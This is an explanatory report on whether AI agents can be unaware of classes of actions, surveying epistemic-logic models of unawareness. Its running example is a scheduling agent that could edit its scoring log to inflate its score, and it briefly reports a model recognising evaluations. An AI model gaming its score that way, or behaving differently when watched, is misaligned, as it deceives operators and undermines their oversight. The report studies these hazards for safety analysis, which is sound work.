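# Can AI agents be unaware of classes of actions, and is unawareness a reliable safety property?

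## What does it mean for an agent to be unaware of an action?

In logic, economics and decision theory, an agent is unaware of something when that thing does not figure in its thinking at all, so the agent does not believe it, disbelieve it or doubt it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and compares it with the better-known cases of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list everything that might happen and give each item a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to settle. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) similarly distinguishes an uncertain agent, which can conceive of an event without knowing whether it happens, from an unaware agent, for which the event is not "present to mind", in a phrase of the economists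 Modica and Rustichini.

An agent can be unaware of things that might happen and of things it could do. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, describes a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She overlooks the possibility that the moth will itself become a pest, as well as other remedies she could have tried, such as a targeted chemical.

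A gap in an AI agent's list of options looks attractive because the agent cannot choose a plan it never considers, but the gap can also be a hazard. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay on AI agents that commit themselves to a policy in advance, describes an early general AI that commits to a policy before conceiving of a possibility that would have changed its choice. Whether a designer can rely on a gap depends on what keeps the action out of the agent's thinking, and for how long.

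### Actions, plans and classes of actions

Franke and de Jager, in *The Relevance of Awareness*, write a decision problem as a structure ⟨S, P, A, U⟩. S is a set of states of the world, P gives each state a probability, A is a set of actions, and U gives the utility of each action in each state. The agent computes an expected utility for every action,

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(s, a), summed over the states s in S,

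and takes an action with the highest value. Now let Γ stand for all the actions that are open to the agent in fact. If A is smaller than Γ, the agent is unaware of whatever lies in Γ but outside A. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) carries this split over to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An action outside A does not receive a low expected utility. The agent never computes one.

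An action here is a single thing the agent does, such as issuing one command. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a token action, a particular event the agent initiates, from an action type, a class of such events. A plan is a series of actions, some of which may depend on how earlier ones turn out. A class of actions is a set of actions or plans with a common description.

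The running example is an agent that schedules computing jobs in a data centre. Users submit jobs with deadlines, and the agent decides which machine runs each job and when. When a job ends, the machine adds a line to a log file with the job's name, deadline and finishing time. At midnight, a scoring program reads the log and scores the agent by the percentage of jobs that finished on time. The class of actions is "change the log", which includes deleting the lines for late jobs, making a finishing time an hour earlier, adding lines for jobs that nobody submitted, and replacing the whole file with one that earns a higher score.

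That description is the designer's, and the agent may think of the same plans under other names. An agent that considers clearing old files off a full disk, and counts the log among them, is considering a plan in the class, even if it gives no thought to its score. So being unaware of the class has to mean not considering any plan in it, under any description. An unaware agent can't choose to change the log, but it can still do so by accident, for example by running a clean-up command with a careless file pattern that deletes the log.

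### Five agents that leave the log alone

Suppose five versions of the scheduler each run for a month and none edits the log. Each earns a daily score of 80 for honest work. A successful edit would raise that day's score to 100, while a failed edit would lead the operators to void it, leaving 0.

The barred agent has thought of editing the log and would do it, but its account can only read the file. The doubtful agent has permission to write, but expects the operators to compare the log with a backup. It puts the chance of success at one in ten, so the edit has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, compared with 80 for honest work. The certain agent gives success a probability of exactly zero. The scrupulous agent thinks the edit would probably work but believes it would be wrong. The unaware agent has never had such a plan among its options.

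Only the last of these is a case of unawareness, though the month's logs look the same for all five. The certain agent comes closest to it, and a referee once told Schipper that many readers of this literature took unawareness to be just another name for belief with probability zero. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* answers with the example of a buyer of a firm who may overlook a possible lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 may simply give the lawsuit probability zero. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 may give "no lawsuit" probability zero. A buyer who is indifferent between all three cannot be giving both probability zero, since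 the two probabilities must add up to one. That buyer behaves as if neither the lawsuit nor its absence were a consideration.

The two conditions also differ in how new evidence can change the agent's beliefs. Under the ordinary updating rule, P(s | T) = P(s and T) / P(T), a state s that starts with zero probability stays at zero after any evidence T that the agent thought possible. An unaware agent hasn't assigned the edit any probability of success, not even zero. If it becomes aware of the edit, it has to assign one for the first time, and that probability may be high.

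Now suppose an operator mentions in a job's notes that the scoring log is an ordinary text file that anyone with write access can edit.

| Agent | Effect of the remark | What would lead it to edit the log |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | None: it knew | Write permission |
| Doubtful | None, unless the remark shifts the odds | A chance of success above eight in ten |
| Certain | None: its zero stays zero | A replacement of its beliefs, not an update of them |
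| Scrupulous | None: its objection stands | Different values, or a case where it judges an edit right, such as a real clerical error |
| Unaware | The edit joins its options and receives a value | Possibly the remark alone |

Franke and de Jager show what merely mentioning an action does. Bob, a baker, is choosing between baking Alice a chocolate cake and doing nothing. The cake is worth 1 if she likes cake and 0.5 if she doesn't; doing nothing is worth 0. Alice points out that he could make shortbread. Her remark adds one action to A, worth 0.4 in every state, without changing any of Bob's probabilities, and repeating it adds nothing further. Bob still bakes the cake, because it is worth at least 0.5. But if he also considers that the eggs may be off, which would make the cake worth −5, shortbread can be the better choice. If he is sure that Alice likes cake, shortbread is better once the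 chance of bad eggs exceeds one in ten.

The scheduler is in Bob's position. After the remark, it may turn out to be barred, doubtful, certain or scrupulous, or it may edit the log that night, depending on its permissions, beliefs and values. A month of untouched logs gives no evidence about how its values would bear on the edit, because it had never considered making one.

### Omission, missing concepts and limited search

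In unawareness by omission, the designer leaves something out of the agent's model. Suppose the scheduler plans with a model that contains only four commands: start, delay, move and cancel a job. Its account has permission to write to the log, but the model contains no file commands, so the agent's plans never include one. A designer might instead include file commands but leave out the fact that the score comes from the log. The agent then cannot plan to raise its score by editing the log. It may still consider overwriting the log, with no reason to do so and no reason to avoid it. This protection is weaker than it first appears, because a full disk could give the agent a reason to overwrite the log to free space.

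An agent has a deeper form of unawareness when it lacks the concepts needed to represent an action. A scheduler that has learned only from queue lengths, running times and a number that arrives at midnight would have no concept of a file, a record or a measurement, so it could not understand the operator's remark. Steele and Stefánsson give the historical example of early industrialists, who could not take a global greenhouse effect into account because it was beyond the science of their day.

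An agent can be partly aware of a concept. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) describe a buyer who has read that quantum computers factor integers quickly but has no notion of the property that sets them apart from other computers. She can still know that such a property exists and draw conclusions about it. Similarly, a scheduler could have the idea of "whatever produces the midnight number" without the concept of a log, and could begin to reason about influencing that source.

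In unawareness by limited search, an agent has everything it needs to think of an action but has not done so. For example, a scheduler built on a language model may have instructions that name the log and explain the scoring, and it may edit other files all day. It has never connected these facts because each job requires it to choose a machine, and it quickly finds an adequate choice. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, illustrate this condition with Inspector Gregory, the detective who gives no thought to the dog that did nothing in the night until Sherlock Holmes mentions it. Gregory could understand the possibility but had not attended to it. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending from conceiving, and both from processing, which is the ability to work out whether a claim is true within some limit of time or memory. Limited computing time can also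 prevent an agent from considering a plan. A scheduler with time to examine only two-step plans will miss a log edit that takes five steps.

These kinds of unawareness overlap. Omission describes a cause, while the other two describe what the agent lacks, so a designer who withholds a concept produces both omission and a missing concept. If the agent is unaware because its search was limited, one remark about the action can make it aware immediately. The remark doesn't help an agent that lacks the concepts until someone teaches it what the words mean. If the designer left the action out, the remark matters only if the agent can add to the model it plans with.

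Some philosophers would not count limited search as unawareness. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson distinguishes what an agent is actively thinking about from what is intelligible to it, and objects to basing a theory of rational choice on active thought because it is fickle. On this view, an agent ought to consider every relevant proposition available to it, including those it has momentarily forgotten. That objection is fair for a theory of how agents should decide, but a safety claim concerns what an agent will do. For that purpose, a plan the agent has not thought of is as absent as one it could not understand, until the agent thinks of it. Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition therefore fits better, since it counts an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection.

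De Canson also points out that a filmgoer who can name only thrillers and comedies need not believe that no other genre exists, and should not be certain of it. Likewise, a scheduler that is unaware of log edits need not believe that good scheduling is the only way to get a high score.

### Other senses of "awareness"

Schipper notes that people sometimes say "aware" when they mean "knowing", as when they say a driver was aware of a red light, and that neuroscientists use the word for having an experience. Unawareness of an action implies nothing about experience, and a scheduler with no inner life could have the edit among its options.

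Research on language models mostly uses a functional sense of awareness. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, defines awareness as a system's capacity to represent and reason about its own states, its capabilities and its surroundings, and distinguishes this from consciousness. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 14,381 items based on the review's scheme, and overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. It defines awareness of a target as the ability to process and conceptualise it. A model with that ability has the concept, but it may answer a question about log editing well and still never bring up log editing while scheduling jobs.

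Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The scheduler might know that it is a language model on a server in a particular data centre, with a score due at midnight, and still not think of the edit. A crude program that tries strings of commands might find the edit while knowing nothing about itself. Situational awareness and awareness of an action are still connected, because knowing where the score comes from is part of planning the edit.

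Evaluation awareness is narrower still. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than real use, and separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The same distinctions matter for the scheduler, because its computation could involve an edit to the log that its written reasoning never mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model whether it is being tested does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Similarly, asking the scheduler about the log would not reveal whether it had considered the log before the question, and would also draw its attention to the log.

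### What "reliable safety property" means

A safety property is a feature of a system that someone offers as a reason to expect the system not to cause a particular harm. It is reliable if it holds across the situations, capability levels and lengths of use that the safety claim covers, and if someone can check that it holds.

For the scheduler, the claim might be that it will never choose to change the log during a year of service, whatever notes users attach to their jobs, and through one planned upgrade to a stronger model. Some of those notes will mention the log, and the stronger model may consider longer plans or have concepts that its predecessor lacked. Even if nothing else changes, the idea of editing the log is more likely to arise the longer the agent is used. Suppose the idea has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising on each job, independently of the others, and the agent handles 1,000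 jobs a day. The chance that it arises at least once is about 1 percent on the first day and about 97 percent over the year. Unawareness could therefore be enough to support the claim for a one-day trial, but not for the whole year.

Being checkable is a separate requirement, and a system can fail it while behaving well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The model's alignment may have been excellent, but the evaluator could not vouch for it. An operator who cannot confirm that the scheduler is unaware of log edits is in the same position.

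## Why does the standard model of knowledge leave no room for unawareness?

Economists and logicians usually describe an agent's knowledge by listing the ways the world might be and stating which of them the agent would consider possible in each case. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that, under three modest assumptions about unawareness, an agent in such a model cannot be unaware of one thing while knowing others. The proof is a few lines long, and critics have attacked nearly every premise.

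### States, events and the operator K

A state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and Ω is the set of all states. An event is a set of states, so "it rained" is the set of states in which it rained. Actions enter the model through facts about them. A scheduler that has never thought of editing its log is unaware of the event "an edit to the log would raise the score", so results about unawareness of events apply to it.

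Dekel and colleagues make up a Sherlock Holmes story in which the household dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at strange dogs. The set of states is Ω = {a, b, c}, with a human intruder in a, a strange dog in b, and no intruder in c. Watson knows what a bark and a howl mean. In state c he hears neither, but he does not realize that he can learn anything from the silence, so he still considers all three states possible. If P(ω) is the set of states he considers possible when ω is the true state, then P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

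Watson knows an event if it holds in every state he considers possible. The knowledge operator K collects the states in which he does:

K(E) = {ω in Ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

The symbol ¬ denotes the complement, so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent does not know E, and K¬K(E) is the set in which he knows that he does not know it.

| Event E | K(E) | ¬K(E) | K¬K(E) | In neither K(E) nor K¬K(E) |
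|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, a human intruder | {a} | {b, c} | {b} | {c} |
| {b}, a canine intruder | {b} | {a, c} | {a} | {c} |
| {a, b}, some intruder | {a, b} | {c} | ∅ | {c} |
| {c}, no intruder | ∅ | Ω | Ω | ∅ |
| Ω, true in every state | Ω | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

On the silent night, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know. That looks like unawareness, and several economists had hoped to model it this way.

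### An agent that always knows what it does not know

Holmes hears the same silence and concludes that nobody came. For him P(c) = {c}, and his sets {a}, {b} and {c} divide Ω without overlapping. Economists took this kind of model, called a partition, from Robert Aumann's 1976 work. An agent with a partition has negative introspection, meaning that whenever it does not know E, it knows that it does not know E (¬K(E) ⊆ K¬K(E)).

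Negative introspection, the principle that someone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it, fails for people who have overlooked a possibility. Dekel and colleagues describe a man who orders a house without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he has never thought about driveway regulations.

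The conflict is immediate on the definition in Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, which they had introduced in 1994. They count an agent as aware of E if it is certain of E or consciously uncertain about it, meaning that it does not know E and knows that it does not. Unawareness is what remains:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).

If the agent has negative introspection, every state in ¬K(E) is also in K¬K(E). No state is then in both ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E), so U(E) = ∅ for every event E. Conversely, if U(E) is always empty, the agent has negative introspection, as Tada (2024) points out in *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*.

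Allowing unawareness on this definition therefore requires giving up negative introspection, but that may not be enough. Modica and Rustichini also wanted awareness to be symmetric, so that an agent is aware of "it rains" exactly when it is aware of "it does not rain". They had proved in 1994 that, given the other usual properties of knowledge, symmetry implies negative introspection and therefore full awareness.

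Dekel and colleagues were not convinced by this definition. Under it, Watson is unaware of {a, b}, "there is an intruder", in state c. But in the table K¬K({a, b}) = ∅, so ¬K¬K({a, b}) = Ω. Watson knows Ω in every state, so he knows that he doesn't know that he doesn't know {a, b}. This knowledge is odd, but it is about {a, b}, and they argue that an agent who has any such knowledge about an event isn't unaware of it. So they left U undefined and asked what follows if it satisfies three axioms.

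### The theorem and its proof

The first axiom, plausibility, keeps half of the earlier definition:

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).

An agent that is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that it does not know E. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who had not foreseen a disease like AIDS. Had someone asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, but the question itself would have made her aware of the possibility.

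KU introspection concerns knowledge of one's own unawareness:

K(U(E)) = ∅.

The agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E, though it may well know that it is unaware of something. A scheduler that knew "I am unaware that the log is editable" would already have that possibility in mind.

AU introspection extends unawareness to itself:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, since it can't be aware of that possibility without being aware of E.

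The remaining assumptions concern knowledge. Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, means that in every state the agent knows whatever is true in all states, such as "machine 4 is busy or it is not". Monotonicity means that if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F), so an agent that knows E also knows everything E implies. Any K built from a rule P, as Watson's was, has both properties, because P(ω) always lies inside Ω, and if it lies inside E, it also lies inside any F that contains E.

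Now suppose that in some state ω the agent is unaware of some event E.

1. By AU introspection, ω lies in U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), ω lies in ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅. Hence ¬K(U(E)) = Ω, and the set in step 2 is ¬K(Ω). So ω lies in ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty and cannot contain ω.

The agent is not unaware of any event E in any state, so U(E) = ∅ for every E. To be unaware of E, the agent would have to not know the fact "I do not know that I am unaware of E". But KU introspection makes this fact true in every state, and by necessitation, the agent knows everything that is true in every state.

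If we drop necessitation but keep monotonicity, steps 1 to 3 still place ω in ¬K(Ω). Every event F lies inside Ω, so by monotonicity an agent that knew any F would also know Ω. At ω, therefore, the agent knows no event at all. The scheduler could be unaware of log edits, but only in states where it also doesn't know which machines are idle or when any job is due.

Without either property, an agent can be unaware of some events and know others. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state case in which the agent, in state c, knows {a, c} and is unaware of {c} and of {a, b}. They object to their own example because the agent in state c is aware of {b} but does not know Ω, and so does not know "b or not b". They argue that an agent that is aware of an event should know such obvious truths about it, a requirement they call weak necessitation, ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω). Adding it to the three axioms gives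 U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F) for any two events E and F, so an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Weak necessitation is stronger than it sounds because the model identifies a claim with the set of states in which it is true. "The log is editable or it is not" and "machine 4 is busy or it is not" are both true in every state, so both are the same event, Ω. The model therefore cannot represent a scheduler that knows the claim about the machine but has never considered the one about the log.

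### Which assumption to give up

Necessitation is an obvious assumption to question, since nobody knows every logical truth. A referee quoted by Tada remarks that if people did, there would be no labour market for mathematicians. Rathke (2023) claims in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that unawareness is incompatible with necessitation, so Dekel and colleagues should not have assumed it. Rathke argues that negative introspection implies necessitation and that unawareness violates negative introspection, so unawareness must also violate necessitation. That doesn't follow, because necessitation can hold without negative introspection, as it does in Watson's model, where K(Ω) = Ω but negative introspection fails in state c.

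Rathke also proposes a replacement for K that removes from K(E) any state in which the agent is unaware of E, and treats an agent that is unaware of any event as unaware of Ω. In Watson's case, the only change is that K(Ω) shrinks from Ω to {a, b}. Tada works through the same operator as an example. It satisfies monotonicity and AU introspection, but in state c the agent is unaware of every event and knows nothing. Watson loses little, because he knew only Ω in state c. A scheduler that knew hundreds of facts about its machines would lose all of them. Dropping necessitation alone therefore can't produce an agent that is competent at its job but unaware of one class of actions, which is the kind of agent this report is about.

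Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, also drops necessitation, keeps monotonicity, and adds truth, the property that an agent knows only what is true, K(E) ⊆ E. The main result is K¬K(Ω) = ∅. K¬K(Ω) is a subset of ¬K(Ω) by truth and of K(Ω) by monotonicity, and those two sets are disjoint. Under monotonicity, ¬K(Ω) is the set of states in which the agent knows nothing, so the result means only that no agent knows that it knows nothing, which is unsurprising. Rathke's conclusion that an agent cannot know whether it knows everything goes well beyond this.

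The case against monotonicity is stronger. If the scheduler knows that machine 4 is idle, monotonicity implies that it also knows that "machine 4 is idle or the log is editable". Modica and Rustichini object that the agent then becomes aware of something through logic alone. But the proof above uses necessitation, not monotonicity, so it still holds if an analyst gives up only monotonicity.

Giving up KU introspection achieves even less, because KU introspection follows from other assumptions. Suppose, contrary to KU introspection, that the agent knows it is unaware of E. By plausibility and monotonicity, it knows that it does not know E, and knows that it does not know that it does not know E. By truth, the latter implies that it does not know that it does not know E, which is a contradiction. Tada proves this as a lemma, and Dekel and colleagues credit Tim van Zandt with a similar argument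 that needs truth only for what the agent knows about its own knowledge.

This leaves AU introspection, which Dekel and colleagues identify as the main source of the conflict. *Unawareness without AU Introspection* (Fukuda 2021) drops it, and Tada reports that unawareness and necessitation can then coexist. Watson's case is an example, if he counts as unaware of an event only when he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. In state c he is unaware of {a}, so U({a}) = {c}. The table shows that he always knows that he doesn't know {c}, so he is never unaware of {c}, and U(U({a})) = ∅. Dekel and colleagues find this completely unreasonable, because it makes Watson aware of exactly which event he is unaware of.

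The set {c} is the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder", but it is also the event "there is no intruder", which Watson is aware of. The model uses the same set for both thoughts, and Watson may have only the thought that there is no intruder. So a failure of AU introspection in this kind of model need not mean that the agent is aware of its own unawareness. AU introspection is reasonable for thoughts, but much less so for sets of states, because several different thoughts can pick out the same set.

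Even plausibility is disputed, because it implies that an agent is aware of everything it knows. Fritz and Lederman observe that you know there are more than four stars in the universe, though you were probably not attending to the number of stars until you read this sentence. Likewise, a scheduler that is unaware of log edits because its search is limited may still know that the log is a text file. Plausibility is a much better fit for an agent that lacks the concept of a log, because that agent knows nothing about logs.

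### Must the axioms hold in every state?

Fritz and Lederman's main objection is to where the proof applies the axioms, rather than to any axiom itself. Some states in a model represent situations the analyst wants to describe, while others are there only to specify what the agent knows. For example, if a coin landed heads, the analyst still needs a state with tails to represent an agent that has not seen the coin. The argument for the three axioms is about what unaware agents are like, so it supports imposing them only on states of the first kind, but the proof needs them to hold in all states.

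They also argue directly that KU introspection should fail in some state. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent that is unaware of E does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. Models usually represent an agent's not knowing something by including, among the states it considers possible, one in which that thing is false. Here, that is a state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of E, and KU introspection rules out such states.

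One model has four states, of which only state 1 represents a situation of interest. In state 1 the agent considers all four states possible, while in any other state it considers only that state possible. Awareness depends on how the states are grouped. The agent is aware of an event only if the event contains all or none of the states in each group.

| State | Groups in the agent's thinking | Aware of {2}? |
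|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | No |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | Yes |
| 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} | No |
| 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} | No |

So U({2}) = {1, 3, 4}. All three axioms hold in state 1, and K satisfies necessitation and monotonicity throughout. The proof fails at step 3 because K(U({2})) is {3, 4}, not the empty set. Then ¬K¬K(U({2})) = {1, 3, 4}, which contains state 1 as step 2 requires, so no contradiction arises. The agent in state 1 knows only Ω, but adding a fifth state that it rules out would give it something substantial to know without changing its unawareness.

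States 3 and 4 are strange if they are read as possibilities the agent has in mind, because in them it knows precisely what it is unaware of. Fritz and Lederman answer that the states need not be read this way, since they only represent what the agent knows and is aware of in state 1. Dekel and colleagues cannot easily object, because their own remedy adds states in which a claim can be neither true nor false. They give up ordinary logic in those states to keep the axioms, while Fritz and Lederman keep ordinary logic and let the axioms fail in states such as 3 and 4.

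Fritz and Lederman then prove their own impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold in only one state. They assume that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. If the agent is aware of some event E, it is also aware of Ω, because E is the same set as E ∩ Ω. Since Ω is the complement of ∅, the agent is aware of ∅ too. And since ∅ is the same set as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, the agent is aware of every event.

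Whether this result is damaging depends on which of their three notions of awareness is at issue: attending, conceiving or processing. For the first two, they reject the assumption that awareness of a sentence joined by "and" requires awareness of each half. Someone can conceive of there being a sheep and no sheep without having the concept of a black hole. But "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" correspond to the same set of states, the empty one. If conceiving is a relation to sets of states, this person therefore conceives of the black hole conjunction without conceiving of its parts. The same goes for attending. Processing is a relation to sentences, and an agent that can work out a sentence joined by "and" can normally work out each half, so standard models may be unable to represent limits on processing.

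A standard model can represent a scheduler that lacks a concept or has overlooked a plan, provided the analyst accepts states in which the axioms fail. It may be unsuitable for a scheduler that runs out of computing time.

### A limit on models, not on agents

Dekel and colleagues proved that the standard model of knowledge, with certain axioms imposed throughout, cannot represent an agent that is unaware of something. Such agents can still exist. A program that plans with four commands, none of which touches a file, is unaware of log edits. Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. When the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's, so later economists built models that give the agent its own, smaller set of states.

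The double role of states is easy to miss because it is common and analysts assume it without saying so. Galanis (2007), in *Theorems and Unawareness*, notes that economists generally assume that the agents in a model see the world as the analyst does, missing no dimension of the problem. According to the referee Tada quotes, putting a probability measure on a set of states already introduces necessitation, because the whole set receives probability one.

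An analyst might list "edit the log" among the scheduler's actions and calculate that honest work has the higher expected score. Her calculation may be correct for the doubtful scheduler, but it cannot describe the unaware one, because a scheduler that chooses from a fixed and fully understood set of actions already knows about the edit. If she removes the edit from the list, she can model what the scheduler does while it is unaware, but she cannot use that model to work out how it might become aware.

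## Does an agent that knows the parts of a plan also have the plan in view?

Suppose the scheduler knows that it can write to the log and that the scoring program reads the log. Together, these facts give it a reason to consider editing the log. Two families of models allow unawareness, which the standard model of knowledge does not, but they differ on whether the scheduler could know both facts without combining them. In the logicians' models, each agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of, and the list can include both facts without their combination. In the economists' models, each agent has a vocabulary, and an agent with the words for both facts is aware of everything those words can express, including the combination.

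### A list of sentences

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, started from the idea that an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their model keeps the states of the standard model and adds an awareness set A(s), which lists the sentences the agent is aware of in state s. An agent knows a sentence implicitly if the sentence is true in every state it considers possible. It knows the sentence explicitly if the sentence is also in A(s):

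explicit knowledge = implicit knowledge + awareness.

Let w be "the scheduler can write to the log" and r be "the scoring program reads the log". Both are true in every state the scheduler considers possible. Its awareness set contains w and r, but not the conjunction "w and r".

| Sentence | Implicitly known | In the awareness set | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r | Yes | Yes | Yes |
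| w and r | Yes | No | No |

In the standard model, an agent that knows w and knows r also knows "w and r", because if each is true in every state the agent considers possible, so is "w and r".

The full version of the paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), puts no restrictions on what an awareness set may contain, so an agent can believe "p and q" without believing "q and p". Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests a use for this. People who search online usually stop at the first satisfactory result, so what they become aware of depends on the order of the list. The same would be true of a scheduler that reads its list of commands from the top and stops at the first adequate one.

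Awareness sets avoid the impossibility theorem because they contain sentences, whereas the standard model has only sets of states. An awareness set can include "machine 4 is busy or it is not" and leave out "the log is editable or it is not", although both are true in every state.

### Building awareness from primitive propositions

Most later work restricts the sets. A primitive proposition is a sentence, such as w or r, that the model does not build out of other sentences. In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo say that awareness is generated by primitive propositions when a sentence is in A(s) if and only if every primitive proposition in it is in A(s).

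The restriction removes the gap in the table. The only primitive propositions in "w and r" are w and r, so an awareness set that contains both must also contain their combination. For the same reason, it must contain "w and not r", "if r then w" and "the scheduler knows that w".

With ten primitive propositions, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible awareness sets, one for each selection of primitives, and any set that contains the parts also contains the whole. The ten propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and each set of combinations corresponds to a different claim. An agent aware of all ten is therefore aware of 2¹⁰²⁴ claims, or more than 10³⁰⁸, which is more than any agent has thought of.

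So awareness of this kind can only mean that the agent has what it needs to form a thought. Schipper, who works mostly with restricted models, asks whether an agent that can think of each part can also think of all of them joined in a very complicated sentence. He notes that failing to connect one's thoughts seems to be a feature of unawareness. The 1988 paper concludes that limiting awareness to primitives is not enough to model an agent with limited resources. The restriction suits a scheduler that lacks the concept of a log, but not one that has every concept it needs and has never put them together.

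### A lattice of state spaces

In *Interactive Unawareness*, an early version of a paper published in 2006, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) reach the same restriction without using sentences. They replace the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary. A projection maps each state in a space with a richer vocabulary to a state in a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The spaces form a lattice, so for any two spaces there is a least rich space that covers both vocabularies.

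For the scheduler, let p be "machine 4 is idle" and q be "an edit to the log would raise the score". There are four possible vocabularies (neither, p only, q only, or both), with nine states in total. Projecting from the richest space to the p-only space maps (p, q) to (p), and projecting again maps (p) to (·), a state that describes neither matter. The scheduler can observe machine 4 but is unaware of log edits.

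| Vocabulary | States | What the scheduler considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | {(p)} in the first two, {(¬p)} in the last two |
| p only | (p), (¬p) | {(p)} in (p), {(¬p)} in (¬p) |
| q only | (q), (¬q) | {(·)} in both |
| Neither | (·) | {(·)} |

Even when the true state is (p, q), the scheduler considers only (p) possible, and that state doesn't specify anything about log edits. The states an agent considers possible always lie in a single space, which is the agent's vocabulary at that point.

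An event now consists of some states in one space plus all the richer states that project to them. The event E, "an edit would raise the score", is {(q), (p, q), (¬p, q)}. Its negation is {(¬q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, ¬q)}. The states (p), (¬p) and (·) belong to neither, because their vocabularies lack q. Halpern and Rêgo describe this as a logic with three values: true, false and undefined.

Heifetz and colleagues use the Modica–Rustichini definition, U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E), and it can be worked out from the table.

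1. The scheduler knows E where every state it considers possible lies in E. That never happens, so K(E) is empty.
2. The model has a separate empty event for each vocabulary, and this one belongs to q. Its negation, ¬K(E), is therefore the set of six states in which q is true or false.
3. The states the scheduler considers possible never lie inside those six either, so K¬K(E) is also the empty event for q, and ¬K¬K(E) is the same six states.
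4. U(E) is the overlap of the sets in steps 2 and 3, which is all six states.

The scheduler is unaware of E in every state where E can be described. It also knows that machine 4 is idle whenever that is true, because (p) is the only state it considers possible in (p), (p, q) and (p, ¬q). The standard model could not represent a competent agent with one such gap in its awareness.

All the axioms behind the impossibility theorem hold here, including necessitation, but the proof fails at the step that uses KU introspection. In the standard model, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the set of all states, and by necessitation the agent must know it. In the lattice, K(U(E)) is the empty event for q, so ¬K(U(E)) contains only six of the nine states. Necessitation requires the scheduler to know the event containing all nine states, but not the six-state event, "an edit would raise the score or it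 would not", which the scheduler does not know.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it knows the trivial truth in that event's vocabulary. It follows that an agent aware of two events is also aware of their combination. If the scheduler is aware of w and of r, the states it considers possible lie in a space whose vocabulary includes both. The combination "w and r" needs no further vocabulary, so the scheduler is aware of it too.

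Halpern and Rêgo prove that the lattice and the awareness set can describe the same things about an agent's knowledge and awareness, provided that primitive propositions generate awareness and agents know what they are aware of. The disagreement over whether an agent can miss a combination therefore comes from the restriction on awareness sets, not from the use of several state spaces.

The two families differ in whose view they describe. An awareness set is part of an outside analyst's description, and an agent who read that description would become aware of everything in it. The lattice includes the scheduler's own view of the world, as the two spaces that leave out q.

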